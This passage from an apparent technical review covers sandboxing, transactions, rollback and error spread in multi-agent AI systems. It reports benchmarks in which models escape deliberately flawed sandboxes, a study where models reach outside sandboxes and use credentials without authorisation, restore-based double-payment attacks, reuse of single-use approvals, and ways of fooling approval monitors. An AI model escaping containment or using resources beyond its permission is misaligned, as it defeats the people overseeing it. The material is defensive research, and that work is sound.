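Of the five commands that took effect, three deleted files in the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A fourth result was unreliable because of temporary files the agent had made. Only one, or 1.5% of the 66, escaped the sandbox's limits.

Jing's paired test, which ran the same commands with the sandbox on and off, is better evidence. Of 88 usable pairs, 45 had a command that ran only with the sandbox off, and no command ran only with it on, so the sandbox blocked about half of these commands. During the first attempt at the test without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

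The gate denied no legitimate operations. The sandbox model denied 11 of 54, but Jing found that five of these only read data and that the real sandbox would have allowed them. The other six were 11.1% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22%. Some of the remaining conflict arose because the gate allowed writing to a temporary folder and the sandbox did not, a mismatch in settings that a developer could fix without weakening either defence.

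Jing worked alone and used one Windows computer, so the results need replication elsewhere. The sandbox surrounded the whole agent, and the study excluded collusion between agents. It therefore provides much more evidence about reach than about q. In a side result that matters for divided runs, 31% of the records disappeared when eight processes wrote to the shared audit log at once. Making the processes take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

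### How often models break out

Few researchers have measured sandbox escapes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted six papers on benchmarks for escapes and similar attacks.

One of the six is the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It consists of 18 container sandboxes, each with a known type of weakness that the researchers added. They told the model to escape but not which weakness was present, and gave it five attempts at each task. A virtual machine around each container kept successful escapes from doing harm.

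In the original tests, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though a later section of the paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5. Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku, for example, escaped in 18% of attempts. Both leading models succeeded in 40% of attempts on tasks of medium difficulty, but no model completed any of the hardest tasks.

Within months of the original tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did better, escaping at least once from all 18 sandboxes. It had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the earlier tests, so not all of the improvement comes from the model. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of its failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and stop the agent.

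These rates apply to sandboxes with known flaws and almost no monitoring. The benchmark excluded previously unknown flaws and escapes from virtual machines. It can't provide an escape rate for a correctly configured, fully patched sandbox.

In the latest measurement, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether models leave a flawed sandbox when nobody has told them to. They published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* on Anthropic's website on November 24. Siren gives a Claude model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a file or a credential. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), Anthropic built 26 of these sandboxes and tested more than 1,700 scenarios. The sandboxes included containers, gVisor and virtual machines.

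The newest models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. They used what was outside without reasonable authorisation in 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't fully know why this improved. The scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so these percentages don't estimate how often escapes happen in normal use.

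When a run is split into sandboxed subtasks, the 21–32% figure matters more than the lower one. A subtask that leaves its sandbox for a harmless reason has still crossed the boundary, and an attacker who controls the subtask could do the same. More sandboxes also mean more settings to get wrong. Using the same tested configuration for every subtask would reduce that risk, but any remaining flaw would affect them all.

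Yang reports that Anthropic reduced a model's attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96% with a prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. Such a prompt is useful against an overeager model but less dependable against prompt injection.

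## Experiments on transactions, rollback and compensation

Even with narrow permissions and a good sandbox, the invoice agent can still write a wrong ledger entry or send a wrong payment. A transaction holds back a subtask's effects until they pass a check, and discards them if they fail. Experiments suggest this works well for files and other state on the agent's own computer. Payments and messages are harder to handle this way, and restoring an agent to an earlier point in its run can make it pay the same bill twice.

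### Commit, compensation and the domino effect

Database engineers call Gray's all-or-nothing rule atomicity. They pair it with isolation, which keeps concurrent transactions from interfering with each other. Under the strictest form of isolation, the result is the same as if they had run one after another. Other users see a transaction's changes only after it commits.

Databases often enforce isolation by locking the records that a transaction uses, which is a problem when a transaction lasts for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that commit separately, each with a compensating transaction. If the first three steps of such a saga succeed and the fourth fails, the database runs

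T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

where C₃ compensates for T₃, and so on. Either every step completes or compensation amends the partial work. The price is that other users can see each step's results before the saga has finished. Suppose the invoice agent posts a ledger entry at 9:00 and reverses it at 9:10. A cash report that the finance director ran at 9:05 is still wrong.

Undoing one part of a run can also force other parts to undo their work. Brian Randell described this danger in 1975 and called it the domino effect. As Randell and Xu (2025) explain in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, a single error can make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if they haven't coordinated how they do it. For example, the matching and ledger subtasks might save their state at different times:

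- 9:00: The matching subtask saves its state.
- 9:01: The ledger subtask saves its state.
- 9:02: The ledger subtask tells the matching subtask which orders the company has already paid.
- 9:03: The matching subtask saves its state again.
- 9:04: The matching subtask sends the ledger subtask a match.
- 9:05: The matching subtask finds an error in its work since 9:03.

The matching subtask rolls back to 9:03, before it sent the match, so the ledger subtask has to roll back to 9:01. That undoes the ledger subtask's 9:02 message, which the matching subtask had already used by 9:03. The matching subtask therefore has to roll back to 9:00, and both subtasks lose all their work.

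Randell's solution was the "conversation", in which processes save their state together, exchange messages only with each other, and move on only when all have passed their tests. A simpler precaution is to make data flow in only one direction. If the ledger subtask never sends anything back to the matching subtask, an error in the ledger can't force the matching subtask to restart.

### Putting payments last

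The invoice agent's effects fall into three kinds, depending on the remedy:

| Effect | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Working files and proposed matches | Erasable | Delete them |
| Posted ledger entry | Compensable | Post a reversing entry |
| Overpayment to a genuine supplier | Compensable | Get a refund or deduct it from the next bill |
| Payment to a thief | Usually irreversible | Ask the bank to try to recover it |
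| Confidential prices emailed to a stranger | Irreversible | None |

The harness can't tell in advance which payments will go to a thief, so it should leave all of them until last.

The program that CaMeL might write for the invoice agent pays each invoice before it opens the next email, so if two emails bill the same order for the right amount, it pays twice. A safer program would read and match all the invoices, draft the ledger entries, check the whole batch, post the entries and only then pay. The check could catch a repeated order number or an unusually large total. Suppliers would wait a little longer for their money, and the harness would need a way to set aside a doubtful invoice without delaying the rest.

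### Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that holds back an agent's effects in this way. It intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen the tool and its arguments, but before the tool runs. In their main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message could reveal the key.

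Cordon handles the task in three stages:

1. It stages the effects. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, which the agent sees and nobody else does. The Slack message waits in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can trace the message back to the logs.
2. It checks all the staged effects together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, even if the agent has reworded the secret on the way. Another stops untrusted text from justifying a change to a sensitive file.
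3. It commits or aborts. To commit, it writes down what it is about to do, makes the file changes permanent and sends the approved messages. To abort, it discards the private copy and cancels the messages. It can also hold a single action until a person approves it.

If the computer crashes during a commit, Cordon uses its written list to finish or undo the file changes. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

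Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that each led to harm, such as sending out a disguised secret or deleting many files. An ordinary agent caused the harm in all 45. They also adapted several existing kinds of defence, which together stopped 14 cases, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon intercepted all 45 before the commit.

This is good evidence that Cordon catches the kinds of harm its designers had in mind, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows the rules and looks for a gap. An interception may also lead only to a request for approval. In one set of timed runs, the approval policy accepted every request, which would defeat the purpose in practice. Cordon made little difference to the agent's success on harmless tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% of a set of Terminal-Bench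 tasks either way.

Agents with Cordon used 23.6–28.4% fewer tokens on the 45 harmful tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that the check often ended harmful runs early, so a company shouldn't expect the same reduction on ordinary work. Waiting for approval made the average task more than 20% slower under two of the three approval policies.

Chen and colleagues measured rollback separately, in 15 trials based on five scripted failures, without calling a model. They compared Cordon with commands from Git, the version-control program that most programmers use:

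| Method | Median rollback | Median full recovery | Leftover differences (median) | Could continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Full recovery time includes the failed step itself and a test of whether the task can continue. Cordon was slower on this measure because it does most of its bookkeeping before anything fails. Its advantage is that it recovers more completely. Git's restore and reset commands left untracked files behind, and even the clean command didn't repair changed file permissions.

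Cordon can't undo side effects it can't observe, such as those of an unsupported plugin. The experiments used one transaction for the whole task. Cordon is designed to start a new transaction when the agent's authority changes, so a run with different permissions for each subtask could have a separate transaction for each. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well that would stop an error in one subtask from reaching the next.

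### Agentic transactions

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, commit work in smaller units. They define an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps

τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

In each step, c is the context the model sees, a is the action it takes and f is the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain invariants. Otherwise the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

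This definition is broad enough to cover Cordon, but Sun and colleagues apply it differently. Their data-analysis agent, ACID-Agent, treats each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result as a transaction. If a cycle fails the check, its files don't enter the workspace and its messages don't enter the agent's memory. The agent can then retry the cycle up to two times.

The check is also different. Cordon looks for forbidden flows of information, whereas ACID-Agent looks for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. One of its tests uses a small second model to measure confidence in a piece of code with n tokens:

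confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token, so the result is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a confidence of 0.71. The agent calculates the confidence once with the evidence from the data in the context and once without it. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again.

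On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0% when both used the model Qwen3.5. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller (77.4% to 74.2%) and ACID-Agent cost five times as much, at $0.61 a task.

In the result most relevant to containment, a version that kept failed attempts in its workspace and memory scored 78.3% on one of the benchmark's six domains, down from 90.0%. This suggests that an agent's discarded work can mislead it later, although scores for the same task in that domain typically varied by about 19 points between runs. The experiment measured correct answers, not damage, and nothing in it was irreversible.

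### Fast snapshots

To roll back a subtask, the harness needs a saved copy of the earlier state, called a checkpoint or snapshot. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that two existing sandbox systems took about a second to save a snapshot and about half a second to restore one. That is fast enough for hourly snapshots but too slow for taking one after every step. When an agent explored many alternative solutions to a programming problem, managing snapshots took 39–51% of its time.

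DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the runs that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed 12.2% of the sandbox's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts later changes in a new layer on top, so it can roll back by switching layers. For a running program, it keeps a frozen copy and starts a new process from that copy. The two processes share memory until one changes something.

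DeltaBox saves a snapshot in 10.83 ms, while the agent is waiting for the model. Restoring one takes 1.86 ms on average, or 9.29 ms if the frozen copy is no longer in memory. Managing snapshots therefore takes only 1–2% of the agent's time.

A rollback has to restore files and memory together. If a matching script has loaded a list of orders and the harness restores only the files, the script will continue with a list that no longer agrees with the files on disk. DeltaBox restores the files before it restarts the process.

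At these speeds, a harness could save a snapshot before every subtask. However, these speeds don't show how often restoring a snapshot would rescue a failed run, and restoring the sandbox can't bring back a production database that the agent deleted on another computer.

The harness also has to detect that something is wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simple system that blocks obviously destructive commands and copies the project folder before any other command that might change it. If the command ends with an error, the system restores the copy. This worked in all 20 failures that Yan induced. But even if those cases were a fair sample, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The agent's model was also small, with about 26 million parameters.

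A more serious limitation is that Yan's system commits any command that ends without an error, even one that deletes the wrong folder. The sandbox also increased the test's running time by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%.

A person can catch some errors that an exit code misses. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* covers YoloFS, a system that stages an agent's changes in the file system so that the user can see their effects and correct them from snapshots. Its designers had examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

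### How a restored agent can pay twice

Banks and other online services often use reference numbers to detect repeated requests. If a program gets no answer to a payment request, it sends the request again with the same number, so the bank recognises the repeat and doesn't pay twice. This works for conventional programs because they can repeat a request exactly.

A language model may not. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. With invented reference numbers, it goes like this:

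1. The harness saves the agent's state.
2. The agent makes up the reference number 4817 and sends $500. The bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
4. The harness restores the saved state, in which the agent hasn't yet paid.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number, 9032, and sends $500. The bank has never seen this number, so it pays again.

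Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers. If he can cause n crashes, he gets $500 × (n + 1). An accidental crash at the wrong moment can also cause a duplicate transfer.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Removing the deliberate randomness from the model's output doesn't reliably fix the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the wording.

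They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit, and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported problems such as CrewAI resending emails and n8n charging customers repeatedly.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse a single-use approval. In another test, an agent received a single-use approval for one action, used it, and was restored to the point just before that use. It then used the approval for a different action. The second use succeeded in both attempts when the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

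Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the system would return the earlier answer without repeating the call. If it meant something different, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run. They haven't built this system, and the second model could make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack.

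More simply, the harness could make the invoice agent's reference number from the supplier number and the invoice number, so that a restored agent could not invent a new one. The bank would still have to check for repeats, and if the company paid an invoice in instalments, each instalment would need its own number.

### When the saved state no longer fits

Paying twice is one example of a wider problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe five ways in which a harness can restore a checkpoint perfectly and still leave the agent in a dangerous position:

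- The checkpoint leaves something out. The agent may remember that it checked an invoice, for example, after an unchecked version of the file has come back.
- The checkpoint combines parts from different moments.
- The outside world has changed since the checkpoint, perhaps because the company has stopped using a supplier.
- The agent makes different choices the second time, but an approval from the first attempt still applies.
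- The agent no longer knows about something it did outside the sandbox, such as a payment.

Wu and colleagues looked for these problems in 1,735 runs on five frameworks. Incomplete checkpoints and different choices each affected about two thirds of the runs. Forgotten outside actions affected only 2.3%, but few of the test tasks involved outside actions. These figures include any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so many of the mismatches wouldn't cause serious harm.

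Changing the order of acting and recording doesn't solve the problem. If the harness crashes between the two steps, it may pay twice if it pays first, and the supplier gets nothing if it records the payment first. Wu and colleagues deliberately caused a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. Failures at exactly that moment should be much rarer in normal use.

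Closing this gap requires help from the outside service, such as checking a reference number or reporting whether a payment went through. Without that help, Cordon's rule against resending is sensible for payments. It risks leaving a bill unpaid, but a supplier is more likely to complain about a missing payment than about an extra one.

There is still little research on rollback. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an old entry in the agent's memory, so fewer than 27 can reverse something outside the agent.

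### Subtasks that run in parallel

Subagents that work at the same time can overwrite each other's files, so a harness can give each one its own copy. Git can create separate working folders, each on its own branch. Some databases also support branches, which start with the same data as the original and store only their own changes.

Sun and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different kinds of work. Subagents with unrelated tasks can each have their own files and permissions. Subagents building something together can work on separate branches and merge them regularly. When several subagents work on the same problem, each can have its own sandbox, and the harness can keep the best result and delete the others. This arrangement is the easiest to contain because nothing needs merging.

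Separate copies also make it safer to undo one subagent's work. *ACRFence* cites a user's report that undoing one agent's changes in Cursor, an AI code editor, also reverted other agents' changes.

Merging can introduce errors. If two subagents change the same line of a file, Git reports a conflict and somebody can resolve it. But changes to different lines can also be incompatible. Suppose a department has $1,000 left in its budget, and two subagents each approve a $700 invoice because their own copy of the ledger shows enough money. The entries are on different lines, so they merge without a conflict, and the department has overspent by $400.

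Database researchers call this write skew. The strictest form of isolation prevents it, because one approval has to come first and the second is then checked against only $300. With separate branches, the harness has to repeat the budget check on the merged ledger before committing.

Some plans can't safely share a run. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of a software company with two ways to release an update. The normal plan requires approval before the release. The emergency plan allows the release first and requires a report afterwards. Either plan is safe alone, but the harness can't safely keep both available. If it allows the release first, the normal plan can no longer get its approval in time, and if it requires approval first, the emergency plan is impossible.

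The algorithm goes through every permitted order of actions and returns either all the safe ways to continue or a proof that there are none. The proof assistant Lean checked the core of the method, but the tests covered the software's logic, not working agents. The harness also needs a list of the possible tool calls that shows which ones refer to the same real action. This is realistic for a routine job like paying invoices but harder for an agent that improvises.

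In another of their examples, a school approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent authorises payment to one supplier, goes back to an earlier checkpoint to compare another, and then merges the two branches. If the harness checks only the restored files, it may ask for the same approval again or go ahead with the second purchase too. The record of approvals and payments, such as the invoice agent's list of paid bills, therefore has to be stored where a restore doesn't change it. The agent can still restore its files and memory as often as necessary.

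## How far ordinary errors spread between subtasks

Suppose the invoice agent's email subtask copies the wrong order number, without any attack or crash, and that number belongs to another supplier's open order for the same amount. The amounts match, so the payment goes to the wrong supplier.

Separate contexts contain ordinary errors only when those errors stay in the work a subagent discards and don't reach its final message. Experiments suggest that fresh contexts work very well when a task breaks into tiny steps that software can compare. In most other arrangements, errors tend to get passed on with the results.

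### Errors that stay in the context

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models all the knowledge and the plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier outputs, its accuracy on later steps fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

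Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect weaker evidence of the same pattern from working agents. In one coding agent based on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one failed attempt. Some of that gap must come from difficult edits, which are more likely to fail both times.

They also use a small model with invented numbers to show why recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If runs never recover, about 10% of them survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

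An agent can recover from an error by starting a new context, provided the error isn't in the text that the harness carries over. For example, a fresh session for each emailed invoice would keep a misread decimal comma in the third invoice from affecting the fourth.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo, Dailey and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

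Their system handles each move separately:

1. A new model call receives the method for choosing a move, the current position and the previous move. It sees nothing else from the run.
2. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning move and the resulting position become the input to the next step.

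The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

A short argument gives the chance of success. Let p be the probability that a vote is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The correct answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all s steps right is

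(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a million steps and p = 0.99, this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that every step is right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k, the required vote lead, from 3 to 4 requires a third more model calls and nearly triples the chance of success. Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so a task of 100 million steps would need only k = 5.

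### Why few tasks divide so cleanly

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the researchers could supply the plan in advance, a few lines describe the whole state, and every step has one right answer that software can compare across attempts. Explaining to a supplier why a payment is late has none of these properties. The explanation may depend on months of correspondence, and two good letters might not share a sentence, so software would have no matching answers to count.

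The formula also assumes that votes err independently and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting picks it more often than a single call would. For example, if a smudged digit makes the model misread one invoice 60% of the time, a single call is right 40% of the time, but voting with k = 4 is right only about 16% of the time.

Checkers that rely on the same evidence have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the invoice company, one check against the purchase order would probably help more than five more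 readings of the same email.

Votes also lose their independence if the agents see each other's answers first. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Failures to correct errors or to reach a sound joint decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen their peers' responses. Some groups suppressed a correct minority answer. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how often discussion helps, but it supports having subagents answer in separate contexts before their answers are compared.

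Parts of the invoice agent's work do fit the method. Extracting an order number is a small step with one right answer, so the harness could run it in three or four fresh sessions and compare the results. Deciding how much to pay for a partial delivery is harder to reduce to such a step.

### What central checking contributes

Most divided agents pass whole results between subagents and don't vote on each step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget:

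- Independent agents work in parallel, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- Decentralised agents debate with each other.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents and checks what they return.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between subagents.

Across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, errors were better contained where something checked the agents' work. The paper's most cited figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution records. The paper calls this measure trace-level error amplification, and it does not compare numbers of wrong answers.

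The task-level measure is closer to what most readers would expect. It divides the share of tasks the team fails by the share a single agent fails, and the paper gives its range as about 1.1 to 1.3. It could never be anywhere near 17. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would score only 1.87. The last column below is the ratio implied by the average completion rates:

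| Arrangement | Trace-level measure | Tasks completed | Implied task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

On these averages, central checking made up for the harm caused by dividing the task without checks, but it did no better than leaving the task undivided, and it took 27.7 turns instead of the undivided task's 7.2. The trace-level measure had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures, which is another reason not to read 17.2 as a measure of damage.

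The orchestrator caught some kinds of error. Agents in centralised teams overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But the effect on success rates varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where subagents could research separate questions, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent on that benchmark looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item, while the team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

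The paper's most robust finding is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Newer models pass that mark on many more tasks, so accuracy alone is becoming a weaker reason to divide a run. The experiment also provides little evidence about chains of subtasks, because the independent agents' results all went straight to the end of the process and no agent built on another's results.

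### How a planted error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents do build on. In *From Spark to Fire*, they planted one false claim and tracked it through several rounds of work. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

Their model gives the probability sᵢ that agent i holds the claim in the next round:

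sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and drops it with probability δ. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold the claim yet. Each agent j whose output it reads passes the claim on with probability β if j holds it, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes it on.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

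βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how densely the agents feed into each other. If every agent reads d others, ρ(A) is simply d. These are the values that best fitted the experiments:

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layered, with exchange inside layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
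| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The low values of δ are the most worrying result. Agents hardly ever dropped the false claim once they adopted it, so almost any network with feedback was above the threshold. For example, in a decentralised team of four, βρ(A) would be 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, more than 40 times δ.

A one-way pipeline has no feedback, so its spectral radius is zero and an error can't build up through repetition, but it can still travel from one end to the other. If each hand-off in the invoice agent passed on an error with the layered value of 0.92 as its probability, an error in the email subtask would get through all three hand-offs 78% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because the matching subtask compares the invoice with a purchase order, and the agents in this experiment had no such record to check against.

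Xie and colleagues also built a defence that tracks where each claim came from as it passes between agents and intervenes when a harmful claim starts to spread. It prevented the planted error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. The defence runs in the message layer, so a developer can add it without rearranging the agents.

### When the messages themselves go wrong

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged only the messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 executions on 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work. Under these faults, a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for a sequential one and 3.2% for a hierarchy. This seems to contradict the finding that central checking contains errors.

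Much of the conflict comes from the names of the arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to a decision agent. The hierarchy replaces the planner, verifier and decision agent with one supervisor, which receives the worker's evidence directly. The flat arrangement is the sequential chain plus a second path that carries the same evidence straight from the worker to the decision agent.

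The flat arrangement therefore has a spare copy of the message, taken before the fault occurs. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the copied message, by losing, delaying or altering it, removing parts of it, or replacing it with an old one. The flat arrangement succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one when that message was lost, but the difference was under 0.7 points when the fault came before the two paths divided. The 53% is therefore mostly evidence for keeping a spare copy taken before the fault.

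Kim and colleagues studied mistakes that agents made themselves, and their orchestrator could compare several subagents' work. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the supervisor depended on one message from one worker, so it had nothing to compare. The hub in the planted-error experiments had many connections, which only helped the false claim spread. A central agent contains an error if it checks incoming results against something the error hasn't affected, but being central isn't enough by itself.

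The 3% figures also depend on a strict definition of success. For some tasks, the final answer had to be based on the evidence that the worker was supposed to deliver, so one run failed despite a correct answer because three required pieces of evidence were lost on the way. This rule makes sense for payments, where an auditor will want the evidence, but it makes the arrangements look more fragile than a count of wrong answers would.

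Losing a message did less damage when the agent had a later chance to get the information again. In 110 web administration runs, a table from a website was lost while the agent was still browsing. The agent later received another table in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of the 82. It failed in all 28 runs where it did not receive another table.

Failures are harder to notice when part of a message is missing than when the whole message is lost. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the whole evidence message was lost. Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found the same weakness in tool use. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible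 wrong value.

The spare path did little about these silent failures. Their share of all failures was 18.6% in the sequential arrangement and 51.6% in the flat one, mainly because the flat arrangement eliminated so many of the obvious failures. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, whereas changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3–27.0%.

### Checks at hand-offs

The remedy for silent errors is to check each message before the next subtask uses it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited 824 execution logs, had experts label the errors that occurred at hand-offs, and sorted them into four types. The invoice examples here are illustrative:

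| Type | Share | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted result | 36.8% | An amount has an extra zero |
| Missing information | 29.1% | The message omits the currency |
| Confused reference | 27.3% | "The March invoice" could mean either of two |
| Wrong agent for the job | 6.8% | The email subagent has to settle a tax question |

Ordinary software can catch most missing information and some confused references if every message has required fields and ID numbers. It can catch an extra zero in an amount only by comparing the amount with another record.

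For errors that fixed rules miss, Lin and colleagues trained a small model called AgentAsk to watch each hand-off and decide whether to ask one of the agents a short question. Training rewarded questions that cleared up the problem and penalized asking too many. AgentAsk improved accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to time and cost. The gain is modest, considering that hand-off errors caused most of the failures in the audit. Asking also helps only if the agent that answers has the right information, and the email subagent that added the zero may well confirm the wrong number.

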